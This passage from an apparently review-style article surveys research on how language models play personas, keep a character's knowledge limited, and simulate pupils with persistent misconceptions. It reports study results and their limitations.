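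Of the 14 models, Qwen3 235B and GLM-5 made the decisions closest to their assigned traits, even though they had two of the larger gaps between questionnaire answers and decisions when they answered as the Assistant. Their flattering self-reports as the Assistant are therefore a poor guide to how well they can play a persona.

### Prompting the model to reflect first

Yang and colleagues then tried to narrow the gap with a prompt called the Chain of Cognitive Alignment. Before deciding, the model has to write down its personality traits and how strong each one is, which of them the situation involves, and how to act consistently with them. The idea comes from psychological research in which people acted more in line with their beliefs when something, such as a mirror, made them aware of themselves.

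The mean gap across 13 models fell 21%, from 1.130 to 0.892. It narrowed for 12 of them, with the largest reductions in MiniMax M2.5 (41%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (37%), and widened by 25% for Qwen3 8B.

Yang and colleagues compared several versions of the prompt on seven models to find out which part mattered. The full prompt reduced the gap by 0.416 on average. That reduction fell to 0.049 without the question about traits, 0.134 without the situation, and 0.079 without the plan. Telling a model to think step by step made the gap slightly worse on average. A simple reminder of the persona reduced the gap by 0.330, most of the benefit of the full prompt, although it made one model worse.

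The 21% figure comes from a single run of each model with and without the reflection, and the starting gaps in that run were often very different from those in the main test. DeepSeek V3.1's starting gap was 1.856, compared with 0.749 in the main test. For the same 13 models, the average gap in the main test was about 0.82 without reflection, lower than the 0.892 measured with reflection in the single run. Comparing the two conditions within the single run is still fair, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

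Putting the questionnaire and the decisions in the same conversation had a larger effect. Across seven models, the mean gap fell from 0.890 to 0.419, and GLM-5's fell from 1.789 to 0.388. The models may have matched their decisions to the answers they had just given, or the questionnaire may have revealed what the test was about. Either way, GLM-5 was able to match its decisions to its self-description much more closely than it did by default. Similarly, *SimpleToM* found that reminding a model of its own answers improved its predictions.

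### Stated beliefs and behaviour in the Trust Game

A personality questionnaire covers general traits, so it may miss what a model would predict for a particular situation. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, asked models how different kinds of people would behave in a specific game, then had the models play those people. In the Trust Game, the first player decides how much of $10 to send to a second player. The amount sent triples, and the second player decides how much to give back. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B played the first player as 50 characters with different demographic details and Big Five traits. The prompt instructed them to base the decision on the character's profile.

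For each of nine attributes, such as age, education or openness, Mannekote and colleagues asked three language models to rank groups of people by how trusting they would be or how much they would send. They compared each ranking with the average amounts that the same model's characters sent. The median correlation across the attributes, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, ranged from 0.00 to 0.83, depending on the model and how the researchers asked. For openness, all three models' rankings matched the order of the amounts sent every time, but for education the correlation was always at least slightly negative.

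Explaining the game before asking for the ranking did not help. The median fell from 0.80 to 0.40 for both Gemma and the smaller Llama, and hardly changed for the larger Llama. When the models predicted dollar amounts, they overestimated how much people's attributes would matter. For openness, their predicted share of the variation in transfers differed from the share in the simulation by 54 to 56 percentage points.

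Some of this inconsistency is in the descriptions. For age, the larger Llama's ranking correlated at −1.00 with its characters' behaviour when the question didn't mention the game, and at 1.00 when the question asked for dollar amounts. The wording of the question didn't affect the transfers, so the stated belief must have reversed. Small groups also make some of these rankings unreliable. If age hardly affects how much the characters send, their order by age is close to arbitrary, and a mismatch doesn't show that the model acted against a firm belief.

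Mannekote and colleagues also put the model's own ranking into the character's prompt. The correlation between belief and behaviour rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but fell from 0.40 to almost zero for Gemma. They then altered the rankings slightly, as a researcher might when testing a different theory of who trusts whom. The characters' behaviour matched the altered rankings poorly, with correlations of 0.30, −0.14 and 0.08. This is a problem for anyone who wants to simulate a population that differs from the model's assumptions.

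Finally, the models predicted what a single character would send over six rounds against a partner who always returned the same amount. Their predictions generally became less accurate the further ahead they predicted. Mannekote and colleagues suggest that models that reason before answering might be more consistent. The *ActTraitBench* results give this limited support, since the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B followed assigned traits well but had a large gap when none were assigned.

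### Reading the answer off the prompt

An obvious objection to these experiments is that the questionnaire is too easy. A model whose prompt says it is compassionate can use that description to agree that it cares about others, but the prompt doesn't specify how many cards to turn over. The gap between questionnaire answers and decisions might then reflect the difference between copying an answer and working one out.

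One way to test this is to leave the trait out of the prompt. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, instead used steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it works. They extracted patterns from descriptions of risk-takers, including some Big Five profiles that never mentioned risk, and added the same patterns during a questionnaire and a task. In four small open models, the patterns clearly raised self-reported risk-taking in 31 of 40 tests but changed actual risk-taking in none of 40.

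A pattern can still reflect the words it came from. When the researchers removed 12 patterns linked to surface features such as wording and answer format, about 65% of the effect on self-reports remained. Shared wording therefore seems to explain only part of the questionnaire result.

Patterns extracted from the models' own risky and cautious choices did the reverse, changing behaviour in all 16 tests but having little effect on self-reports. However, only 7% of the behavioural effect carried over between the card game and a game in which the player inflates a balloon without bursting it. The patterns may have changed only how the models played one game, and the study offers little evidence of a general risk preference that governs both their self-reports and their behaviour.

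### Whether human links hold for models

Another objection is that using these tasks assumes models connect traits with actions as people do. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that even in people, correlations between Big Five traits and specific behaviours rarely exceed 0.20. An accurate portrayal of an agreeable person might include only slightly more sycophancy than usual. Kocielnik and colleagues replaced the broad questions with ones about the task itself, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully. The answers predicted behaviour much better than the Big Five did when the questions and the task were in the same conversation.

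More specific questions did not make the personas' self-reports a reliable guide to their behaviour, however. When 11 models played 30 characters and answered the questions in a separate conversation from the tasks, the characters mostly made self-reports steadier. Without characters, self-reports from nine of the models had not predicted behaviour across conversations, and adding characters did not change this for any of the nine. The characters were chosen for variety, though, and a character's job or background may give no clear reason to be more honest or take more risks. The result is therefore weaker evidence about characters whose descriptions do bear on the decision.

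*ActTraitBench* answers the objection only in part. Its tasks reflect personality in people, but the researchers selected the tasks and calculated their correlations with personality using largely the same group of people, which probably makes the correlations look stronger than they are. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that a task may not measure the same thing in a model as it does in people. For example, the Assistant has no use for a cup, so the price it names for a decorated one may reflect its idea of sensible spending rather than a taste for art.

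Other experiments have found human-like links between traits and decisions. In *Interpolative Decoding* (2025), characters with more honesty-humility and agreeableness gave away more of $100 to an anonymous coworker, while emotionality made no difference, as in studies of people. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026), extraverted characters moved around more in a social game (correlation 0.58). Neurotic characters withdrew from others, whereas neurotic people in the same kind of game tended to keep switching strategy.

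The clearest counterexample to *The Personality Illusion* comes from a study of one of the same models, Llama 3.3 70B. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had the model choose among nine places to look for food, where both the reward and the danger from a predator increased from the first place to the ninth. Characters whose prompt said they generally saw risk-taking as worthwhile chose place 7.18 on average. Those with the prompt the researchers labelled risk-averse averaged 3.11, though neither prompt mentioned the game.

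The wording of these prompts probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. The bold characters' prompt also said that they leaned towards the bolder option when a choice involved risk, which is close to an instruction. When Okada and colleagues used Big Five descriptions instead, the characters' appetite for risk still followed the prompt but varied over a little more than half the range. The objection about reading the answer off the prompt therefore applies to decisions too. A model acts on a trait more readily when the prompt already describes some of the behaviour that the trait implies.

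A trait prompt can change a model's decisions without the model playing the trait well. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) used placebo traits as a comparison when matching simulated players to real ones. Even a placebo could improve the match, because varying its level produced some variation in the choices. A persona's effect can also depend on details that should not matter. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) changed only the size of the payoffs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. When no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more as a selfish character than as a cooperative one. With larger payoffs, Claude and Gemini cooperated more as the cooperative character.

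Characters can also follow a trait too rigidly. Okada and colleagues first tried a prompt describing someone who generally saw risk-taking as unwise and leaned towards the safer option. All 50 agents with this prompt chose the safest place in all 120 rounds. The researchers dropped this prompt and kept one that told their risk-averse characters to weigh gains and losses evenly. The original characters would probably have scored as suitably cautious on a questionnaire, but a cautious person would be unlikely to pass up even a small risk 120 times in a row.

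## Playing a character who knows less than the model

To play a character who knows less than it does, a model has to leave knowledge out, rather than add something as it would to portray a trait. A language model has learned about smartphones, film plots and dozens of languages, and in a game its prompt may also contain facts that the character hasn't discovered. Knowledge leaks when the character uses something that only the model should know. People also find it hard to set aside what they know when they reason about someone who knows less, a problem psychologists call the curse of knowledge.

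### An overheard conversation in Spanish

Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, studied leaks using the kind of prompt a game might send to a model. In one scene, two mechanics talk in Spanish about a mirror hidden in the warehouse. A character who doesn't understand Spanish overhears them, and a companion then asks her what they said.

The model that writes her reply receives a character sheet and a record of the scene. The record contains the full Spanish sentence and a list of the languages she speaks, which doesn't include Spanish. The model has to infer from this list that she heard the words without understanding them, and write a line that reveals nothing more. She could say that two mechanics were speaking Spanish and she didn't understand a word. Google's Gemma-4-31B instead had her say that they were talking about a mirror in the warehouse.

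This reply has several possible explanations. The model may not have inferred that she doesn't understand Spanish. It may have guessed the warehouse, which is a likely hiding place in a game. Or it may have inferred that she couldn't understand the sentence but used the information in it anyway.

### Twin scenes and net use

To measure guessing, Zhang wrote each scene in two versions that differ only in the hidden object and its location. Suppose the twin of the warehouse scene has a rope in the basement. A reply to the warehouse scene uses the hidden fact if it mentions the mirror or the warehouse. If it mentions the rope or the basement, it must be a guess, because neither appears in that version. The measure is:

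net use = share of replies naming the scene's own hidden fact − share naming the twin's

For example, if seven of ten replies name the hidden fact and one names the twin's fact, net use is 70 − 10 = 60 percentage points. A model that always guessed the basement would be right in one version and wrong in the other, so its net use would be zero. Net use is an average over many replies, so it can't show whether a particular reply was a leak or a lucky guess.

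A model could also score zero by never reporting anything. Zhang therefore included scenes in which the character does speak the language, has a working translator or can hear the speakers, and counted how often the character passed on what she had learned. A model plays the character well only if it withholds the fact when she could not have learned it and reports it when she could.

### How often the characters leaked

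Zhang ran the scenes on 11 open-weight models. Net use was 66.7 points when the character didn't speak the language and 72.2 points when the speech was in English but the record marked it as inaudible to her. Every model scored above 45 in both cases. One character dismissed a conversation he couldn't have heard as "some drunken rambling about losing a glove in a sewer". Net use was still about 50 points when the companion asked only what to do next, without asking for the content.

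Most of the models correctly identified what the character could perceive. In a separate conversation, Zhang gave them the same sheet and record and asked whether the character could hear and understand the speech. For the foreign-language scenes, ten of the 11 models answered correctly at least 87% of the time. Net use in the scenes they got right was 68.4 points, slightly higher than the overall figure. A few models misread the record more often. GLM-4.7-Flash always answered that the character understood the foreign speech, and Phi-4 identified inaudible speech in only 34% of scenes.

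Playing a character who knows less than the model is a clear case of the gap between describing a behaviour and producing it. The failures resemble those in *SimpleToM*, except that here the mistakes are in the character's own words.

Some of the leaks occurred because the model had to infer that the character didn't speak the language. Stating this plainly in the prompt lowered net use by 32.7 points, or about half, but six models still scored between 39 and 69. Some replies contradicted themselves. In one, a character said she couldn't understand a word and then added, "Something about the parking lot, though."

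A second set of scenes, with invented characters, covered other reasons a character might not know something. Net use was 74.7 points for unheard speech, 72.0 for other people's private messages, 60.6 for actions the character couldn't see and 35.6 for speech in an unknown language. In one scene, Mira Sen is out of earshot when Alex says that a glove is in the church. Qwen3.5-9B answered no when asked separately whether she heard him, but when writing as Mira, it had her say that she heard Alex mention the glove in the church, though he wasn't speaking to her directly.

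The hidden facts also affected what characters did, so a character can keep quiet about a secret and still act on it. When four of the models had to choose which of two places a character would search, they chose a given place 49 to 63 points more often if the fact she couldn't know pointed to it.

In two model families, larger models generally leaked more. In the Qwen3.5 family, net use rose from 13.9 points for the smallest model to 82.7 for one about 11 times its size. In the Gemma-4 family, it rose from 12.8 to 69.7 at 12 billion parameters, then fell to 45.7 at 31 billion. The smallest models may leak less only because they make less use of anything in the scene.

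Proprietary models did much better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 never exceeded 1 point in the main tests, while Claude Opus 5.5 reached at most 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at most 9.0. They relayed what the character was allowed to know about 99% of the time, so evasive answers don't explain their low scores. Zhang gave them only the direct question about what was said, which had produced the most leaks in the open models. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5.5, which scored 26.0 when the prompt only listed the character's languages, though this fell to 3.0 when it was set to reason for longer. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the large open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 71.2 on the same test.

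### The same scene in a different format

Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B often used speech their character could not hear in Zhang's first set of scenes, but rarely in the second, although the character was equally unable to hear it in both. The two sets used different prompt formats, so Zhang started with the second format and replaced one part at a time with its counterpart from the first to find out which difference mattered. The table gives net use of unheard speech in points. The last column also includes a change to the general role-play instructions.

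| Model | Second format | New layout of the record | New character sheet | New question | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 | 62 | 1 | 14 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9 | 19 | 68 | 9 | 78 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 31 | 87 | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.5 | 8.9 | 15.1 | 9.4 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | not tested | 21.4 |

None of these changes affected what the character could hear. Rearranging the record alone made Gemma-4-31B leak in most replies, while Qwen3.8-27B was far more sensitive to the character sheet. Both effects recurred in 96 new scenes, where the layout alone raised Gemma-4-31B from 0 to 96 points. The other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1 point with all the changes combined.

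A developer who tested Gemma-4-31B only in the second format would conclude that it keeps secrets perfectly, which is true in that format but badly wrong for the other. The evidence for the four steady proprietary models is better, but the test is still narrow because it covers only two formats and short scenes with one hidden fact each.

### Writing as the author, and thinking first

Zhang suggests the leaks may come from fiction. Novels often translate foreign speech for the reader and report things a character missed, so a model may continue a scene as someone who sees everything. If so, telling the model to write the character's line as the scene's author should produce about as many leaks as telling it to be the character.

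The model's net use of foreign and unheard speech was nearly as high when it wrote as the author (76 and 81 points) as it was in role-play (82 and 87). When it narrated the scene, with no reason to hide anything, it scored 95 and 97. The results fit the explanation but don't establish it, because Zhang didn't examine the models' training text or internal activity. They do suggest that the leaks don't depend on telling the model that it is the character.

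Across seven open models, reasoning before the reply left leaks of foreign speech almost unchanged and lowered leaks of unheard speech by 8.5 points. Nearly all of that drop came from Qwen3.8-27B, which fell from 73 to 18. GLM-4.7-Flash leaked more foreign speech when it reasoned (89 points, up from 63). In one case, it wrote in its reasoning that two people were gossiping in a language the character didn't understand, then revealed in its reply where the wallet was.

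### Giving the model only what the character observes

One remedy is to have the model list what the character can perceive and then answer from the list. This lowered net use of the hidden fact by about 65% on average, but it worked only if the list left that fact out. Gemma-4-31B and three other models wrote lists without it and then leaked almost nothing. GLM-4.7-Flash included it in 91% of its lists for foreign speech.

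Another approach is to have a model filter the scene before the character replies, but this tended to remove too much. For example, Qwen3.8-27B reduced a Japanese remark to the fact that someone had said something in Japanese, even when the character spoke Japanese.

The most reliable remedy was to have the game's software build a separate view of the scene for each character. The software already records who can perceive what, so this didn't depend on the model's judgement. If a character can't clearly see Alex hide a glove, her view includes only that Alex appears to put something away. Average net use of the four kinds of hidden information fell from 60.7 points to zero, and characters still reported what they were allowed to know. Deleting the whole event also stopped the leaks, but characters then mentioned the part they had observed in only 32% of replies, compared with 100% with the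 filtered view.

With this remedy, the model doesn't have to act out ignorance because it lacks the fact. It would probably leak again if the Spanish sentence returned to its prompt. That hardly matters to a game developer, but it does matter when one model has to write a whole scene in which a mechanic knows the secret and an eavesdropper doesn't, because the model needs the fact for one character and must withhold it from the other. A filter also can't help the model play a pupil who can't yet do long division, since there is no sentence to delete.

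The filter also relies on an accurate record of what each character knows. In *Staying In Character*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such records for eight novels. They used a language model to extract facts from each scene and list the characters who could know them, then checked the results. They then asked characters 4,386 multiple-choice questions. Some were about things the character could know at that point in the story, and others were questions the character should decline to answer.

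With the full system, characters declined 81.2% of the questions they shouldn't have been able to answer and correctly answered 68.1% of those they should. Without the limits on who could see which fact, the figures fell to 49.8% and 55.0%. The system otherwise had the same facts available, so the limits accounted for much of the drop. Characters still answered almost a fifth of the questions they should have declined. The books include *Dracula* and *Treasure Island*, so the model may have learned some of the answers in training, and filtering the prompt can't remove that knowledge.

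### Facts the model learned in training

*CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of knowledge with 40 real and fictional characters. For example, a model playing William Shakespeare has to say whether he knows Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy in *The Queen's Gambit*. In a separate conversation, it has to say who taught her to play chess. The options include the correct answer, which is a custodian called Mr. Shaibel, but Shakespeare should choose "I cannot answer that question".

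GPT-5.5 recognised what its characters couldn't know 86.9% of the time but declined only 45.2% of the detailed questions. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figures were 94.0% and 64.4%. Almost all the failures involved questions about people and characters outside the role's own world. When GPT-5.5 was playing a historical figure and was asked about a modern concept such as a smartphone, it recognised the limit and then broke it in only 4.5% of cases, compared with 87.8% for questions like the one about Beth Harmon.

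Han, Park and colleagues attribute many of these failures to models not suppressing facts they know. That explanation fits the two newer models. When they recognised that the character couldn't know someone but answered anyway, GPT-5.5 was factually correct about 81% of the time and Gemini about 95%. The explanation fits GPT-4o poorly, because only about 11% of its answers in such cases were correct. When it answered wrongly, it failed to decline but didn't leak the true fact. The failures may also be partly due to the instructions, which were to select the correct answer as well as to answer as the character would.

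When GPT-4o first had to say whether the character knew the person, it declined to answer the detailed question that followed 80.6% of the time, up from 10.4%. It may have been applying the limit on the character's knowledge or merely staying consistent with the "no" it had just given, and either would be enough for someone who wants a believable Shakespeare.

Developers and researchers also ask models to act as if it were an earlier date. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) gave three models a false cutoff date for their knowledge. The models changed their answers as intended about 82.5% of the time when the question asked directly about something that had changed since that date, such as who was president, but only about 19.2% of the time when a later event affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model that is supposed to know nothing after 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics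 will take place in 2020, but the models tended to say 2021, an answer that depends on knowing about the pandemic. Reasoning models had success rates from 48% to 72% on these indirect questions.

Reasoning was less helpful when the influence of later knowledge was harder to spot. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to forecast events using only what was known before 2023. The instruction removed only 48% of the models' advantage on events covered by their training over events that came later. The reasoning models had a larger remaining advantage than the others, although 98.8% of their written reasoning contained no reference to later events.

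Harder questions about recent events could have produced the same pattern, so Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from late 2024, a period that DeepSeek-V3.2's training covered but GPT-5.1's did not. DeepSeek's forecasts had an average squared error of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1. On events that neither model could have known about, GPT-5.1 was slightly more accurate. These results make leaked knowledge a more likely explanation than question difficulty.

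A character can also deny knowing something and still be influenced by it. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 models answer surveys as people who had never heard of certain products, ingredients and organisations. They paired each real item, such as psyllium husk (a source of dietary fibre), with a similar-looking invented one ("Psyllyer humb"). When asked, the characters never claimed to know the real items, but they rated those with a good record 0.32 points higher than the invented ones on a seven-point scale.

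The effect is small. By comparison, an expert character who was free to use the model's knowledge rated good items at least 2.8 points above bad ones. Real names may also sound more trustworthy than made-up ones, but that can't easily explain why characters rated hazardous household chemicals 0.57 points lower for safety than their invented counterparts. This suggests that some knowledge of the hazards affected the ratings.

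### Characters who have died

A historical character should know nothing about events after their death. In *Concept Incongruence*, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four models play 100 people who died between 1890 and 1993, and asked the characters who was president of the United States at various times. The researchers expected each character to answer questions about the years before their death and decline questions about the years after it.

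Llama 3.1 8B declined 18.7% of the questions about later years, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 9.6%, and the other two models under 3%. Llama often declined and then answered anyway. For example, its Marie Curie said she didn't know who the 46th president was, then asked her husband and reported that it was Joe Biden.

Unlike most of the models in Zhang's scenes, Llama had some difficulty recognising the limit itself. When asked whether a person was dead or alive, it was right every time about someone else but only 88.9% of the time about the person it was playing. Bai and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activity, to detect whether the person was dead. The probe was almost 100% accurate when Llama was asked for information about the person and about 85% accurate when Llama was playing them. It couldn't identify the precise year of death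 in either case, which may be why the models that sometimes declined to answer did so gradually more often after a character's death instead of changing abruptly.

When Llama was given the character's year of death and told to compare the dates, the share of later questions it declined rose by 75.5 points. Llama had named every president correctly when it wasn't playing a character. In role-play, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell to 92%, and the stricter instructions also lowered it by another 6.5 points.

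Llama's accuracy fell much further, from 85.0% to 38.6%, on yes-or-no questions about whether a work of art came out in a given year. Some of these errors may be faithful role-play, since a man who died in 1900 would have good reason to say no when asked whether a film came out in 1975. The drop therefore doesn't show whether playing a character changes what the model itself represents as true.

A user who asks a simulated Marie Curie about current politics may want her opinion more than historical accuracy, and Bai and colleagues accept that users could want the character either to answer or to decline. Their basic prompt didn't specify which, so a low rate of declining is weaker evidence of failure here than in a scene whose record marks the character as unable to hear.

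### False claims about a character's life

A convincing character also has to notice mistakes about their own life. In *Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2024) wrote 990 questions with false premises for nine well-known characters. Half contained a mistake that the character should be able to correct. One asked Beethoven whether he remembered his friend Karl Amenda teaching him the violin and viola, when his teacher was a relative, Franz Rovantini. The other half mentioned something the character couldn't have heard of. One asked Martin Luther King Jr. whether he was the son of Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python programming language.

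None of the 21 models handled more than 65% of either kind of mistake correctly, and most did worse on mistakes about the character's own life. Playing Beethoven, for example, Llama 3 8B fondly recalled Amenda's patient teaching. Playing King, it correctly denied being van Rossum's son but repeated the description of van Rossum as the creator of Python without any sign of confusion. The answer was true but out of character, because King could not have known what Python was.

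Different help worked for each of the two kinds of mistake. To avoid mistakes about the character's life, Llama needed facts, such as the name of Beethoven's teacher. Letting it look up passages from the character's Wikipedia article raised its score on these from 27.0% to 49.5%, while showing it four sample answers hardly helped. For things the character couldn't have heard of, it needed an example of how a person sounds when a question makes no sense to him, as when it played King. Here the sample answers worked better, raising its score from 58.2% to 79.0%, compared with 66.1% for looking things up.

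## Playing a learner who makes mistakes

A model playing a pupil has to withhold facts and also give wrong answers to problems it could easily solve. Its mistakes have to be ones a child would make, because trainee teachers practise on simulated pupils and developers use them to test automated tutors.

A misconception is a rule that yields particular wrong answers. Suppose a girl adds fractions by adding the top numbers and adding the bottom numbers, so she works out 1/2 + 1/3 as 2/5 instead of 5/6. If her next problem is 1/4 + 2/3, she should answer 3/7. Both the correct answer, 11/12, and a random mistake such as 5/7 would be out of character. She should still get 1/2 × 1/3 right, because multiplying the tops and the bottoms is the correct method there.

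Her rule also affects how she responds to a teacher. If the teacher says only that 2/5 is wrong, she might check her adding, get 2/5 again and ask what the problem is. If the teacher asks whether 2/5 is more or less than the half she started with, she has a reason to doubt her method. She might say, "Less. But I added some on, so it should be more." If she immediately converted both fractions to sixths, she would be using a method the hint hadn't taught her.

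Models can make many mistakes that few pupils would make. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) compared faulty programs written by models posing as students with programs by real students, and counted the edits needed to turn each into its closest real match. Claude Sonnet 4's best average was 16.35 edits, while the averages for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often exceeded 80. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) points out that different lines of reasoning can lead to the same mistake, so even a realistic wrong answer is weak evidence on its own that a model is following a particular faulty rule. A test therefore needs several problems that the same rule would get wrong.

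Models also have trouble working out which wrong answer a misconception leads to when the prompt describes the misconception. Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, gave models multiple-choice maths questions and asked which answer a pupil with a certain misconception would choose. For example, a pupil who thinks the range of a list is its largest number should say that the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10 is 17. Accuracy was 92.4% for solving the problems but 66.3% for choosing the pupil's wrong answer in one comparison, and 74.1% and 40.6% in another. Vague descriptions may explain some of the difference. Ross and Andreas note that a description saying only that a pupil doesn't subtract the smallest number from the largest could fit many wrong answers.

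### The competence paradox

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, use the term "competence paradox" for the problem of asking a broadly capable model to behave like someone with partial knowledge. They argue that a model can't "unknow" a method, so its expertise still shapes its reasoning when it plays a novice. Its mistakes may then be superficial changes to a correct solution rather than the results of a stable misconception, and fluent conversation can hide the difference.

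They propose giving each simulated pupil an epistemic boundary, an explicit statement of the concepts, strategies and resources she can use at a given moment and the misconceptions or gaps that cause her errors. For the girl adding fractions, the boundary would include whole-number addition and her faulty rule but exclude common denominators. To be valid, a simulated pupil must apply her misconception wherever it is relevant, and her explanations must follow from the boundary and stay consistent across equivalent problems and over a conversation. On everything else, she must perform at her expected level, without expert shortcuts or random errors.

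Yuan and colleagues also grade simulators by how fully their designers specify what the pupil knows, from E0 (not at all) to E4 (fitted to data from real learners). A system that only tells the model to be confused about one programming concept is at E1. MATHVC, a simulated maths classroom, is at E3 because it keeps a record of what each pupil understands and misunderstands. If a pupil's line mentions a quantity missing from that record, the software rejects the line or has the model write another.

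The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. Its argument about unknowing explains why a model's expertise could show up in the answers it gives as a pupil, but not why it must. People can't unlearn fractions at will either, yet Yuan and colleagues mention human experts who pretend not to know something so that a learner will explain it to them. So knowing the right method can't fully explain why a model plays a novice badly.

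### Dropping the misconception at any correction

In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (May 2026), Do, Sonkar and Sachan tested seven open models for what they call misconception faithfulness, which means keeping a misconception until a teacher's feedback addresses it. They gave each model a maths problem and a wrong answer that results from a known misconception. The prompt told the model that it was a student who believed this answer was correct, but didn't state the misconception. It also included feedback from a teacher, who then asked for the student's current answer.

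The feedback came in three versions. Targeted feedback addressed the misconception behind the wrong answer. Misaligned feedback addressed a different misconception about the same topic, and generic feedback said only that the answer was wrong and asked the student to try again. A faithful pupil should switch to the correct answer much more often after targeted feedback than after the other two. The study's Selective Flip Score measures this difference:

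selective flip score = correction rate after targeted feedback − average of the rates after misaligned and generic feedback

A pupil who always corrected the answer after targeted feedback and never otherwise would score 1, while one who was equally likely to correct it whatever the feedback contained would score 0. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.91 − (0.89 + 0.73)/2 = 0.10. The table shows how often five of the models switched to the correct answer on one of the two sets of problems.

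| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 4B | 94% | 93% | 92% | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 80B (thinking) | 96% | 95% | 95% | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

No model scored above 0.14 on either set of problems, even when a second prompt instructed it to consider whether the feedback was relevant to its approach. The models best at finding the right answer after generic feedback were generally the least selective.

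In one problem, the pupil had to solve |x + 1| = −14 and had answered 13. The equation has no solution, because an absolute value can't be negative. In the misaligned version, the teacher warned against splitting up the expression inside the bars. Qwen3 80B's pupil replied that she had forgotten that absolute values can't be negative, which this teacher had never mentioned. The model had evidently solved the problem itself and then presented its solution as the pupil's discovery.

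The study didn't include real pupils, so it is unclear what score would be realistic. Some children would find a careless slip if told to try again, and even a misaligned hint might make them think. But it is hard to believe that pupils with a settled misconception would correct more than 90% of their answers after hearing only that they were wrong.

Do and colleagues conclude that unclear instructions aren't the cause. This conclusion is too strong, because their prompts never stated the misconception. The second prompt told the model to think about how it had approached the problem but didn't describe that approach. A further experiment, in which the models first explained the wrong answer in a sentence, partly answers this objection. Several of the stronger models gave coherent explanations that matched the misconception. They still abandoned it after feedback, even though the conversation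 now contained their own account of the pupil's reasoning.

### Leaks despite a detailed profile

A November 2026 study, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska's *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026), examined simulated pupils whose prompts did specify their misconceptions. Teachers had practised on three such children, each with a profile of what the child had mastered and what the child had to keep getting wrong:

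- Raphael, in third grade, always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one in each column, so he works out 325 − 74 as 351 instead of 251. He knows his subtraction facts up to 20 and understands place value. If a teacher shows him how to borrow, he may follow the steps but goes back to his own method on the next problem.
- Cecilia, in first grade, adds by drawing circles and counting on from the first number. She doesn't know that 6 + 2 and 2 + 6 are equal.
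- Caleb, in fifth grade, is identifying a mystery powder. He thinks he has to compare all five of its properties with those of every known substance, even when fewer comparisons would settle the matter.

Xu and colleagues use "competence leakage" to describe a simulated pupil showing knowledge or reasoning beyond its profile. One such pupil, Raphael, was supposed to subtract the smaller digit from the larger one in each column. When a teacher asked how many apples would be left if she took 30 from 325, he gave the correct answer, 295, instead of the 315 his method produces. In another case, he said he had probably gone wrong by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger one each time, although he was not supposed to be aware of this mistake.

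The 130 conversations contained 3,339 replies from the pupils, and human reviewers found 488 violations of the profiles. The researchers selected conversations with at least one violation, so these figures don't show how often such pupils fail in general. Knowledge leaks made up 66.9% of the violations for Raphael, 55.4% for Caleb and 36.5% for Cecilia. Inappropriate awareness of a mistake, or learning from the teacher when the profile ruled it out, made up another 7.7 to 12.4%.

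Xu and colleagues describe excess competence as the main failure for all three children, but for Cecilia it accounted for at most 44% of violations. The simulated pupils can also know less than they should. When a teacher asked Raphael to take 70 from 120, he said he didn't know, although his faulty method gives 150.

The researchers then tested models on questions that had produced leaks from Raphael and Caleb. They always included the profile in the prompt but varied the amount and form of the earlier conversation. The table shows how often GPT-5.3-chat, which had originally played both boys, violated the profile again.

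| What came before the teacher's question | Raphael | Caleb |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier conversation | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| Earlier conversation, included in the instructions | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| Earlier conversation, as a normal dialogue | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| A new version of the conversation, with the model's own replies | 70.0% | 33.3% |

The rates are high partly because the same model had already failed these questions, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the rates. Asking the question alone produced the fewest violations in four of the five model configurations. A simulator that passes a test of single questions may therefore still fail in a lesson.

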